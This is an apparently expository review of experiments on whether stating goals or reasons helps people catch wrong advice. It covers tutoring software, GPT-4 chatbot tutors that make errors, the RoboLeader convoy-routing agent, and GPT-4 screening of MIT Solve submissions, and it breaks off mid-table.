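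A related study shows what can happen when people know the goal but lack the knowledge to go with it. In *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions*, Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair (1984) had people set up various devices. Some followed a list of steps. Others used a menu that named the main parts of the job, such as turning on a radio and tuning it to the right station, and gave the detailed steps only on request. Both groups knew the overall task.

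Kieras's 1985 summary reports that the menu more than halved the time needed for the radio. But it made people 39% to 71% slower on some unfamiliar devices, because they often tried to manage with very little instruction. When asked to connect an indicator lamp to a laboratory stimulator, many of the electronics experts read only the overall task, plugged the lamp into the wrong socket, and then spent a long time trying to make it work, even though the detailed steps were still available in the menu.

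## Tutoring software that names the goal, and chatbot tutors that make mistakes

Jean McKendree's *Effective Feedback Content for Tutoring Complex Skills* (1990) compared three kinds of feedback for students who made mistakes in the Geometry Tutor, a program that taught them to build proofs. One kind only flagged the error, another explained why the step was wrong, and the third named the goal to pursue.

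Suppose a student wants to prove that two triangles are congruent, meaning identical in shape and size, and cites the side-angle-side rule. The rule needs two matching sides and the angle between them, but the student has used a different angle. The program could reply "that is incorrect". It could say "that angle is not between the two sides". Or it could say "you need the angles between these sides to match, so try to prove that first". (These messages are invented.)

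Students who received goal feedback corrected their wrong steps more often than the other students, and they still had an advantage after the program stopped giving feedback.

McKendree also built a computer simulation of the learner to find out why. In the simulation, a message about the goal applied directly to the problem, while a reason for the error did not indicate the right step. Goal messages also made it easier to work out how the subgoals add up to the whole proof. Catrambone's subgoal labels seem to work similarly, although his students saw them before trying the new problems.

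The program had already detected the error for every student, so students only had to fix it. A goal suggests what could replace the wrong step, whereas a reason for the error helps a student see why the step had to be removed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing the goal helps students fix errors, at least in geometry, but it didn't test whether knowing the goal helps anyone notice them.

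### Faster corrections, but similar exam scores

The Geometry Tutor came from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews ten years of the group's work. Each of the group's tutors contained rules that could solve the problems it set, and it compared each of the student's steps with those rules. It stayed silent while the student was on a path to a correct solution. When the student left that path, it could explain the error or suggest what to do.

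Another of these programs taught LISP, a programming language, and checked students' code almost symbol by symbol. In one exercise, students write a function that takes a number and lists the whole numbers from 1 up to it, and the function has to count down. A student who starts the counter at 1 gets a message that the starting value can't be a constant, because it has to differ each time the function runs, followed by a question about how the function receives that value.

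The group compared students who got explanations like this with students who learned only that they had made an error.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each time a rule applied | 15% | 22% |
| Errors corrected at the first attempt | 65% | 38% |
| Score on a quiz straight afterwards | 90% | 91% |
| Score on the final exam | 76% | 80% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough estimate of how many practice steps were still wrong after one attempt at correction: about five in 100 with explanations and about 14 in 100 without them. The explanations helped students get through the exercises but had no detectable effect on what they knew at the end, since the small differences on the quiz and the exam were well within chance.

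McKendree did find a lasting benefit, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that the amount of practice explains the difference. The LISP students did enough exercises to reach a high standard with or without explanations, so the explanations only saved them time. McKendree's geometry students did a fixed number of problems in roughly the same time. Some of those without good feedback still had misunderstandings at the end, so good feedback led to higher scores.

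That probably isn't the whole explanation. In an earlier study, McKendree had also found faster progress and no lasting benefit. She then rewrote the messages to fit the specific problems, and in the second study final achievement improved too. Unless the amount of practice also changed between her two studies, the content of the messages must have mattered. Some of the LISP messages explained an error, while others reminded students of their goal, such as inserting a new value into a list. McKendree's comparison is therefore the better test of naming a goal, since the LISP comparison tests explanations in general.

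A later LISP experiment supports the idea that explanations help mainly by getting students to a working solution. Three groups could get the program's advice in different ways, and they scored 55% to 58% on tests afterwards. A fourth group could only ask whether a finished solution was correct. This group took about three times as long as students who got immediate feedback, failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, and scored 43% on the tests.

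In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) had earlier run a similar comparison with 55 students on easier lessons. Students without a tutor who gave up after at least five tries saw a correct solution. They learned about as much as everyone else and found the exercises easiest. Students who got immediate feedback found the exercises harder, but their impressions of how well they had learned the material matched their test scores better. People need that kind of accurate self-knowledge to decide when to trust an adviser.

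Students rarely asked for help when it was optional. Of the 11 who could ask the program to check their code at any time, only three ever did, and four asked for an explanation of any kind. The electronics experts with the indicator lamp behaved similarly. If people have to request an explanation, perhaps few of those who need one will get it.

Anderson and colleagues admit that designers tend to "wax on" in their messages, while students just want to solve the problem. In a study of the group's algebra program, students did slightly better with terse messages than with longer ones in more natural English, though the difference could have been due to chance. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, reviewed more than 100 works on feedback and found no consistent pattern. In two large meta-analyses, about a third of the studies found that feedback made learning worse.

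One experiment in Shute's review resembles McKendree's. College students read a long passage, answered 16 questions about it and received feedback of varying complexity. Those who saw only the correct answers were better at correcting their errors than those who also read why their answers were wrong. Both experiments suggest that explaining a mistake helps students less than telling them what to do instead.

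In all the tutoring experiments so far, the tutor was almost always right. When students wrote a complete LISP program that the tutor did not recognise, the program worked only about 5% of the time. When a tutor is that reliable, any message that makes students follow its advice faster will seem to help.

### A chatbot that was right half the time

Chatbots based on large language models can discuss almost any school subject, but they have no built-in set of correct rules for checking a student's steps. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbot tutors that used OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

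In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and students then worked on practice problems. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some also had a plain chatbot, and some had a chatbot that gave guided hints. Afterwards everyone took a closed-book exam without a laptop. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot received the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The guided chatbot also received the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the steps to reach it, and the mistakes students were likely to make. Its instructions were to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and never to give the full solution.

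The table shows the average scores. For the two chatbot groups, they are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guided chatbot raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it scored about the same on the exam as the textbook group. Students who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the guided one thought it had improved their exam scores.

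To find out how often the plain chatbot was wrong, the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. In the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they report that it was right 51% of the time. In 42% of its answers the method was wrong, and in 8% the method was right but the arithmetic was not. They then estimated how these errors affected students' scores. If L is the share of answers with a faulty method on a given problem and A is the share with faulty arithmetic, the plain chatbot's effect on practice scores, compared with the textbook group, was:

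Effect = 0.362 − 0.448L − 0.492A

With the average error rates (L = 0.42 and A = 0.08), this gives a gain of 13.5 percentage points, very close to the gain in the table. On a problem that the chatbot always got right, the gain would be 36 points. On a problem where its method was always wrong, students would score nine points below those who had only a textbook.

The same calculation helps explain the guided chatbot's large lead during practice. On problems the plain chatbot always got right, the guided group gained about 34 points, much the same as the plain group. So most of the lead seems to come from the correct solutions the guided chatbot had been given, rather than from its hints. The hints may have mattered more for the exam, since students with the guided chatbot had to do some of the work themselves.

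The evidence that the errors hurt students on the exam is weaker. When the plain chatbot's method was always wrong on a practice problem, the estimated effect was to lower scores on the matching exam question by three points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points lower to about five points higher. Bastani and colleagues take the lack of a clear effect as a sign that students were copying answers without studying them, because a student who had learned a wrong method would have used it again. Faulty arithmetic also did about as much damage during practice as faulty methods, although students should find arithmetic slips easier to catch. The students' most common messages simply asked for the answer.

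Copying seems the most likely explanation, but the interval is wide enough that some students may also have learned wrong methods. The error rates come from the researchers' own questions, so they only approximate what each student saw.

The plain chatbot's errors did not hurt the guided group in practice, but the guided chatbot had the correct solutions and rarely made those errors. The experiment changed both whether the chatbot gave hints or answers and whether it had the correct solutions, so it can't show whether students would have caught a wrong hint.

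A chatbot that gets half of its high-school mathematics wrong is now out of date. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 report on a trial in UK classrooms, gives a much lower error rate for LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Human tutors checked its messages before students saw them, and an audit found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One of the five referred to an answer of 2 when the right number was 3. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because many tutoring messages only ask a question and contain no answer to get wrong. Still, mistakes have clearly become rarer, which is good for students overall but may give them less reason to check.

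### How many learners notice

Some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams. In a question about who owned dogs or cats, the model brought in birds and fish, and a student can see that the question doesn't mention them. In six other cases, it explained when to use two measures of correlation but left out that one of them, Spearman's, also suits ranked data. A student who didn't already know this would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The researchers were more worried about the second kind of error, because it can teach a wrong idea without anyone noticing.

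In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They had an online textbook and could search the internet. Every answer came with a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

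The errors lowered practice scores considerably. Learners who encountered them got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right on average, while learners whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% right. The comparison was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could account for part of the gap. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but if many had noticed and found the right answer elsewhere, their practice scores would not have been so low.

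Some learners checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for a pharmacist who reads "haloperidol, for gout", but not for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict or already have the wrong idea. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and learners who trusted it less reported more of its errors. Practice scores also dropped more among learners who knew less about statistics. Li suggests introducing chatbots only after students have learned the basics, but beginners are often the people who most want a tutor.

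In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners 12 mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback from a language model that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a fourth group got no feedback. Learners improved more with feedback that was always wrong than with none. They also spent more time on the problems, felt more confused and rated the feedback as less accurate. The researchers suggest that the learners spotted the mistakes and thought harder as a result.

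Learners who got correct feedback also improved. Those whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant improvement, although that doesn't prove they did worse than the others. Learners soon notice if a tutor is always wrong. A tutor that is wrong some of the time is more like a real chatbot and probably harder to deal with, because the learner has to judge each message separately.

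Prior knowledge had a narrower effect here than in Li's study. Learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback, but their knowledge made no detectable difference to how the feedback affected their learning. One possible reason is that learners in this study received feedback on problem-solving tasks, so they may have had their own work to compare it with, whereas Li's learners could ask the chatbot to explain something they had never understood.

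Noticing a mistake may not make people much more careful either. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students with human and AI tutors, students thought less of a tutor that made a mistake, but usually explained the mistake away or played it down. One student said a piece of code copied a list and kept only the strings. The code actually dropped the strings, but the AI tutor accepted the answer. The student realised this only when the tutor showed model answers, and called the mistake "expected".

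Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested shorter chatbot answers and answers that always expressed uncertainty. Learners given shorter answers caught more logical errors but didn't consult other sources more often. Constant expressions of uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. A warning on every message doesn't show which message is wrong, so it mostly encourages learners to rely on the chatbot less.

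Shorter answers may have helped because the faulty step had less text around it. That would fit the older finding that students do no worse with terse messages, and it gives designers another reason to keep a stated purpose brief.

### Are hints safer than worked answers?

None of these studies tested the same error both as a hint that explains the goal and as a worked answer, which is the most important comparison for this topic. McKendree compared goals with other kinds of feedback, but the tutor's advice was correct. Bastani and colleagues compared hints with answers, but only the plain chatbot made many errors. The studies with planted errors varied how often the chatbot was wrong, how much it wrote or how sure it sounded.

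*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compares teaching methods more cleanly. After each attempt at setting up an equation, 400 adults saw the correct equation alone, a general explanation, an explanation of their own error, or a series of guiding questions. But the experimenters planted no errors in the feedback, so the study also can't show which method is safest when the tutor is wrong.

*Math Education With Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a wrong explanation against an answer with no explanation. In a preregistered experiment with 1,200 participants, people learned more from a correct answer with an explanation written by a language model than from the correct answer alone, especially if they tried the problem first. A second experiment used explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned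 less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer.

So a partly wrong explanation can teach more than a correct answer with no explanation, perhaps because much of the method is still sound. The experiment doesn't show that the explanation helped anyone reject wrong advice, because it had no group who saw the wrong answer without an explanation. The result may also depend on the kind of error, since learners can still use the method if the explanation contains only an arithmetic slip, but would have much less to use if the method itself were wrong.

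A direct test could use the parallel-line problem. Suppose a tutor confuses parallel with perpendicular and gives the worked answer 3x + 2y = 0. This line does pass through (−2, 3), so a student who checks only the point will accept it. Now suppose the tutor instead gives the hint "the new line must have the same slope as the old one, so use −3/2". The hint states the right goal but gives the wrong slope. A student who rearranges the original equation finds that its slope is 2/3, notices the mismatch, and can use the right slope to solve the problem.

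If the tutor gets the goal wrong too, the hint might be "make the new line cross the old one at a right angle, so use −3/2". The slope then fits the stated goal. The student can still catch the mistake by rereading the question, which asks for a parallel line, but a student who has forgotten what "parallel" means will probably follow the hint.

Hints may be safer than full answers because a student can't simply copy a hint, and doing the next step may expose a contradiction that would go unnoticed in a finished solution. But a wrong hint can waste more time than a wrong answer, and it gives the student no final result to check. McKendree's students readily followed goal messages because the messages were useful, and that habit could lead them into mistakes with a less reliable tutor.

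Knowing the goal doesn't always protect a student from a chatbot's confident mistakes. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who had a clear exercise to complete and a program that tested each attempt. The chatbot failed to solve the exercise several times, then told the student it was impossible. The exercise was solvable, but the student would have needed some independent reason to think so before looking for another solution.

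## A convoy-routing agent that gives its reason for each recommendation

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two US Army Research Laboratory experiments in which people took advice from a piece of software. Unlike the programming student whose chatbot called a solvable exercise impossible, they could check the advice against messages from a commander, which showed when it was out of date. Some people received bare instructions and others received the same instructions with a reason, so the experiments come close to a direct test of the hypothesis.

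The software, RoboLeader, manages a team of robots for one person. In the simulation, that person led three vehicles, one with a crew and two without, along a planned route through a city. Whenever the convoy neared a possible hazard, such as a bomb or dense fog, an icon appeared on the map and RoboLeader recommended a detour. The person could accept the detour or stay on the planned route. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader made 18 recommendations, 12 right and 6 wrong.

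The commander sent text messages confirming some hazards and reporting that others had cleared. In each mission, two of these messages meant that the person should overrule RoboLeader. They were easy to miss because a message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Meanwhile, the person had to watch camera feeds for enemies and answer questions about the surroundings.

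Sixty people, with an average age of 21, trained for about an hour and a half and then worked in one of three groups of 20. One group saw only a recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, for example "due to Potential IED" (improvised explosive device, a homemade bomb). The third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind it, such as one or four hours.

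| RoboLeader's message | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Right advice rejected, out of 12 | Correct decisions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| with the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| with the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |

Adding the reason cut the average number of wrong recommendations people accepted by about two-thirds. The averages are imprecise because each group had 20 people, but the 95% confidence intervals (2.2 to 4.3 without the reason, 0.5 to 1.7 with it) do not overlap. Of the 20 people who got recommendations with nothing added, six accepted every wrong one and two rejected them all. Nine of the 20 who got recommendations with only the reason added rejected all the wrong ones.

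When people were given the reason, they rejected 81% of the wrong advice, up from 46% without it. Their rejection of right advice barely changed, at 9% compared with 7%, a difference well within chance. So they became better at telling good advice from bad, as hypothesized, rather than just more likely to reject advice. The improvement is less clear in the total number of correct decisions, which rose by only 1.6 out of 18, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, because two-thirds of the advice was right and people already accepted nearly all of that.

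### Why naming the hazard helped

The map already showed the hazard, and all three groups received everything they needed to choose the right route without RoboLeader's help, so the reason added no new information. It probably helped by showing people what to check.

To take an invented example, suppose the commander reports that engineers have removed a bomb near the market, and several messages later RoboLeader recommends a detour. Someone who reads only "change route" has to work out which hazard prompted the recommendation and then remember that it has gone, but someone who also reads "due to Potential IED" knows to look for a message about a bomb. The check was also quick, as people given the reason took 7.5 seconds on average to decide, about the same as people without it.

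Wright and colleagues suggest, more generally, that some insight into the agent's reasoning made people confident enough to overrule it. Both accounts could be right. The researchers tracked people's eyes but used the data to estimate mental workload, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who saw the agent's reason went back to the commander's messages more often.

The experiment provides less evidence about the value of stating a goal, because all three groups knew from their training that detours were meant to avoid danger. Only the fact behind each recommendation varied. The wrong recommendations also fitted this goal, since a detour is a sensible response to a bomb. The mistake was believing the bomb was still there. This resembles the case of allopurinol for an infected joint, except that the commander's messages supplied the independent knowledge needed to catch the error.

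Nor does the experiment test repair, because a convoy leader who rejected a wrong detour was automatically on the right route.

Wright and colleagues count incorrect acceptances as complacency, but when the agent gave no reason, some of them may have been sensible caution. They had told everyone that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route. A person who couldn't remember whether the commander had cleared a hazard therefore had good grounds to accept, because an unnecessary detour would do little harm and staying on the route might mean driving over a bomb.

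### Why the age of the report undid most of the gain

Adding the age of the report raised incorrect acceptances from 1.14 to 2.65, which undid nearly three-quarters of the improvement. This is surprising, because a report's age seems relevant when the hazard may have cleared since.

Nobody had told people how to use the number. They knew it showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but not whether a one-hour-old report of a bomb outweighed a message from the commander that the road was clear, or whether a six-hour-old report of fog should count for anything. Wright and colleagues think the number created ambiguity and that people resolved it by deferring to the agent.

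They also suggest, less convincingly, that the extra information may have overwhelmed people. The extra information was a single number, and people who saw it decided almost as quickly as the others. Their overall workload ratings were no higher, and if anything they reported less time pressure and frustration than people who saw only the reason.

The spread of the scores fits ambiguity better. Twelve of the 60 participants made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of those 12 had seen the age of the report, even though their group did worse on average than the group with the reason alone. Perhaps some people settled on a sensible rule for using the age and others on a bad one. The age may instead have made RoboLeader look well informed. A follow-up study that taught people how to use the age of a report could help separate these explanations, and the training might also make the age useful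 to them.

### Lower trust and better decisions

People used RoboLeader best when it gave the reason for each recommendation without the reason's age, but they also trusted it least then. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, the average was 58.6 with bare recommendations, 54.4 with the reason, and 61.6 with the reason and its age. Only the difference between the last two was statistically reliable. Usability ratings followed a similar pattern, except that the group given the reason alone was reliably below both of the others.

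This makes sense for an agent that is wrong a third of the time. Someone who catches five of its six mistakes has seen more evidence that it is unreliable than someone who catches fewer than three. Wright and colleagues also conclude that giving the reason made people more critical of the recommendations. If a designer had chosen among the three messages by asking users which system they liked, they would have rejected the one that worked best.

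### When people could see more of the situation

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. For the second, Wright and colleagues recruited another 60 people and showed them hazards on the detour as well. RoboLeader's reasons became longer as a result. A typical one listed a potential bomb, a potential sniper and dense fog, marked H, M and L for high, medium and low influence on the recommendation.

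This time the reasons made no statistically significant difference. Incorrect acceptances averaged 1.00 with bare recommendations, 0.90 with reasons and 1.50 with reasons and their ages. The average for bare recommendations was down from 3.25 in the first experiment, which the researchers take as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency.

But people in the second experiment also rejected far more of the right advice. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") helps to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. If z(x) converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, then:

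d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of zero, no matter how much advice they reject. The values below are rough because they come from group averages rather than each person's decisions.

| Experiment | RoboLeader's message | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | recommendation only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 |
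| First | with the reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 |
| First | with the reason and its age | 56% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Second | recommendation only | 83% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Second | with the reasons | 85% | 32% | 1.5 |
| Second | with the reasons and their ages | 75% | 26% | 1.3 |

When RoboLeader gave no reasons, people who saw more of the map were much more suspicious of it but hardly better at judging it. They rejected nearly four of its 12 right recommendations, compared with less than one in the first experiment, and each rejection meant driving into a real hazard. Overall, they made 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, slightly fewer than the 14.1 in the first experiment.

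Explanations may have stopped helping for several reasons. People were already rejecting most of the wrong advice, which left little room for improvement. They also had to compare several hazards on two routes, whereas in the first experiment they could decide by finding one message about one hazard. They could check whether there was a sniper on the map, but they couldn't easily check whether a sniper should be rated M.

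The longer messages also took time to read, so decisions took about 12.5 seconds with reasons and 10.9 without. People who saw the reasons and how old each one was spotted an average of 40 enemies on the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw the reasons alone, but this difference was only borderline significant.

Reasons may be useful mainly to people who are already inclined to question the machine. A questionnaire measured how readily each participant tended to rely on automation. Among participants who saw reasons, those with low scores rejected more of the wrong advice than those with high scores. Participants who saw bare recommendations showed no such gap. However, the groups were small and the statistical test for this pattern was not significant.

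### Plans for several vehicles

Both RoboLeader experiments draw on Chen and colleagues' three-level transparency scheme, and RoboLeader's reasons belong to the middle level. The levels follow an older theory by the psychologist Mica Endsley. In that theory, a pilot, for example, first perceives three enemy aircraft, then understands what their formation means, and then predicts what they will do.

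According to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), Chen and colleagues thought that an operator in a hurry might need only two of the three levels, the proposed action and the expected result. Nobody had tested that suggestion at the time of the review.

The best evidence for showing more comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles on missions such as searching a boat. For each mission the agent offered two plans and recommended Plan A, which was the right choice five times in eight. The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasoning, including how speed, sensor coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had affected its choice. The fullest also listed uncertainties, such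 as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's review, either directly or by subtraction. The last column combines them, using the agent's five-in-eight record.

| The agent showed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| its plans | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| its plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
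| its plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasoning helped people accept right plans about as much as it helped them reject wrong ones. Because right plans were more common, roughly seven of the 11 points it added to overall accuracy came from accepting them. Nearly all of the benefit from the statements of uncertainty, though, came from rejecting wrong plans. In RoboLeader's first experiment, people already accepted 93% of the right advice without being given a reason, so almost the only way to improve was to catch more mistakes.

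Extra detail helped here, whereas the age of a report did harm, probably because a statement about fog points to a particular weakness in a particular plan. A person who knows that the mission depends on speed can see at once that the fog matters, but has to decide what the age of a report implies.

Mercado and colleagues' experiment also tested explanations under favorable conditions. According to Bhaskara, the information supporting the agent's recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so people could check a wrong plan against accurate information. An agent that misreads the situation will often give a false reason along with its bad plan, and the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with that.

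The other studies Bhaskara reviewed had mixed results. In a later vehicle-planning study by Stowers and colleagues, every display included the agent's reasoning, and people accepted correct plans most often when the display also included predictions and uncertainty. The published results do not show whether the differences were statistically significant. In a study of route planning for a squad of soldiers with a robot, people who saw the agent's reasoning used less fuel than those who saw only the basic routes, but adding predictions increased fuel use again. From the five studies, Bhaskara concludes that showing an agent's reasoning generally improves performance, but that adding further information does not reliably improve it more.

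Bhaskara also notes that researchers had mostly not tested why reasoning helps. The usual theory is that it helps people understand the agent, but only one of the five studies measured people's awareness of the situation, and none tested whether they understood the agent better. Wright and colleagues did measure awareness in their 2017 report, and the reason did not reliably improve it in either experiment. Yet the reason helped people catch RoboLeader's mistakes in the first experiment, which again suggests that it worked by pointing them to the right thing to check.

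### A car that explains its braking

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared announcing an action with stating the reason for it, in a setting where people have far less time to think. In a driving simulator, 64 students drove a car that braked by itself if a pedestrian or debris suddenly appeared. One group first heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

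The researchers measured six aspects of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a difference in only one, how often drivers ran over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only the action did so 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Drivers who heard only the reason did no better than those who heard nothing. So announcing the action seems to have made people drive worse unless the reason came with it. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to sit back and let the car take charge, even though they still had to steer.

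This result is fragile because, with six measures, a researcher has a fair chance of finding one difference by luck. A standard correction would leave this one just short of significance. The car was also never wrong. It braked only when something was in the way, so the study can't show whether "Obstacle ahead" would help a driver notice a false alarm. It probably would, since the driver can look at the road, but there is only about a second to do so.

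Here too, drivers did not prefer the message they performed best with. The message that gave both the action and the reason went with the fewest excursions but also the most negative feelings. Drivers felt best about the car when it told them only about the obstacle.

### An agent that changes its mind after announcing its task

RoboLeader's recommendation stayed the same while the person considered it. Many newer agents choose again at every moment, so a stated intention can go out of date almost immediately. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied such an agent in Overcooked-AI, a game where a person and an AI player make soup together in a cramped kitchen.

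One part of the agent picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion or serving the soup, and another part carries it out. The researchers had the agent announce its current subtask in short phrases, such as "Now I'll" followed by the task. Of the 38 participants, 14 saw the announcements as text, 10 heard them spoken and 14 got none. Each person played four 80-second rounds.

The announcements did not reliably improve performance. People who received them scored 114 points a round on average, and people who didn't scored 125, a gap that could be due to chance. Those with announcements seemed to improve faster, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the announcements may help people adapt to the agent. But the averages imply that people with announcements started about 18 points behind and finished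 about four points behind, so much of their faster improvement may have been catching up.

Most participants were experienced gamers, which may partly explain the result. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an earlier Minecraft experiment by Rohan Paleja and colleagues, in which simple reports of what an agent was doing helped novices, but explanations made experts perform worse. Experts who have already worked out how to coordinate with an agent may gain little from hearing what it is about to do.

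The agent also didn't have to do what it announced. It chose its subtask again at every step of a game that ran at ten frames a second, but the researchers left at least six seconds between announcements to avoid overwhelming people. "I'll get an onion" could be true when the agent announced it and false a moment later, with no correction. One participant complained that the agent announced one thing "and then did B or C".

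These rationales were faithful in one sense, because they reported the choice that was driving the agent at that instant. They still misled people who took them as plans. Unlike a commander's intent, which outlasts the plan, the agent's aim could change within a tenth of a second, so a partner could not base decisions on it.

People seem to have minded this most when the agent spoke aloud. On a seven-point scale, those who heard announcements rated their bond with the agent 3.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech sounds like a promise, so people are more annoyed when it is broken. Some people who had text also didn't notice it until the last rounds. The spoken group had only ten people, and the computer voices varied between browsers, so the sound of the voice could account for some of the difference.

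Nobody in the game had to approve or reject the agent's choices, so the study doesn't measure incorrect acceptance. It does show a situation where a stated aim can be less useful than an instruction. One participant would rather have heard "Get out the way" than "I'm trying to serve a plate", because a player blocking a narrow kitchen has to work out from the second message that they should move.

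## Screening proposals with AI verdicts and written justifications

RoboLeader's most useful reason was a few words long, and a message from the commander could confirm or refute it. A large language model can add several hundred words of argument to any recommendation, even when nobody will ever send such a message. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from a field experiment with this kind of advice.

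*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could help with the first screening of submissions to MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs yearly competitions for ventures tackling social problems. The programme's staff normally reject about half of the submissions before outside judges see the rest. In the study, 228 people screened 48 submissions drawn at random from the 531 in a 2024 competition on health care. The screeners were 72 staff, judges or other affiliates of MIT Solve and 156 students or recent graduates.

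Each person screened between 10 and 30 submissions under two of three conditions, in random order. The three conditions were working alone, seeing GPT-4's verdict, and seeing the verdict with a written justification of around 200 words. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per submission. Together they made 3,002 decisions, about 62 for each submission.

A submission had to meet five criteria. Three were factual: whether the venture had at least a prototype, addressed the competition's question, and depended on technology. The other two called for judgement: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside judge's time.

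The researchers made GPT-4 screen strictly. Their prompt told it to pass only submissions that clearly met the criterion, and a submission failed that criterion if GPT-4 rated it less than 75% likely to meet it, a cut-off the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 submissions (42%), whereas people working alone passed 68% of those they saw.

### Where the justification changed decisions

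The table shows how often people made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. Those working alone did not see the recommendation, so their figures show how often they reached the same decision without it.

| GPT-4's verdict | Alone | With the verdict | With the verdict and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass (20 submissions) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| reject on a matter of fact (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
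| reject on a matter of judgement (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The justification made no detectable difference in the first two rows. But when GPT-4 rejected a submission on a matter of judgement, the justification raised the share of people who also rejected it from 44% to 56%, a statistically significant increase. People working alone disagreed most with these rejections. Because these rejections made up only about a third of the advice, overall agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 73% to 75%.

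MIT Solve's affiliates, who know the competition well but not necessarily medicine, were swayed towards these rejections about as easily as the students. They were swayed less than the students when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission. Seeing the verdict and justification raised the pass rate by 16 percentage points among students but only three among affiliates, compared with working alone.

### Did the decisions get better?

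Nobody can look up whether an early-stage venture deserves to advance, so Lane and colleagues asked MIT Solve judges to score the submissions on four qualities and averaged the scores. If reviewers choose well, the submissions they pass should score higher than the ones they reject. The table shows the difference.

| Quality scored by the judges | Alone | With the verdict | With the verdict and justification |
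|---|---|---|---|
| alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

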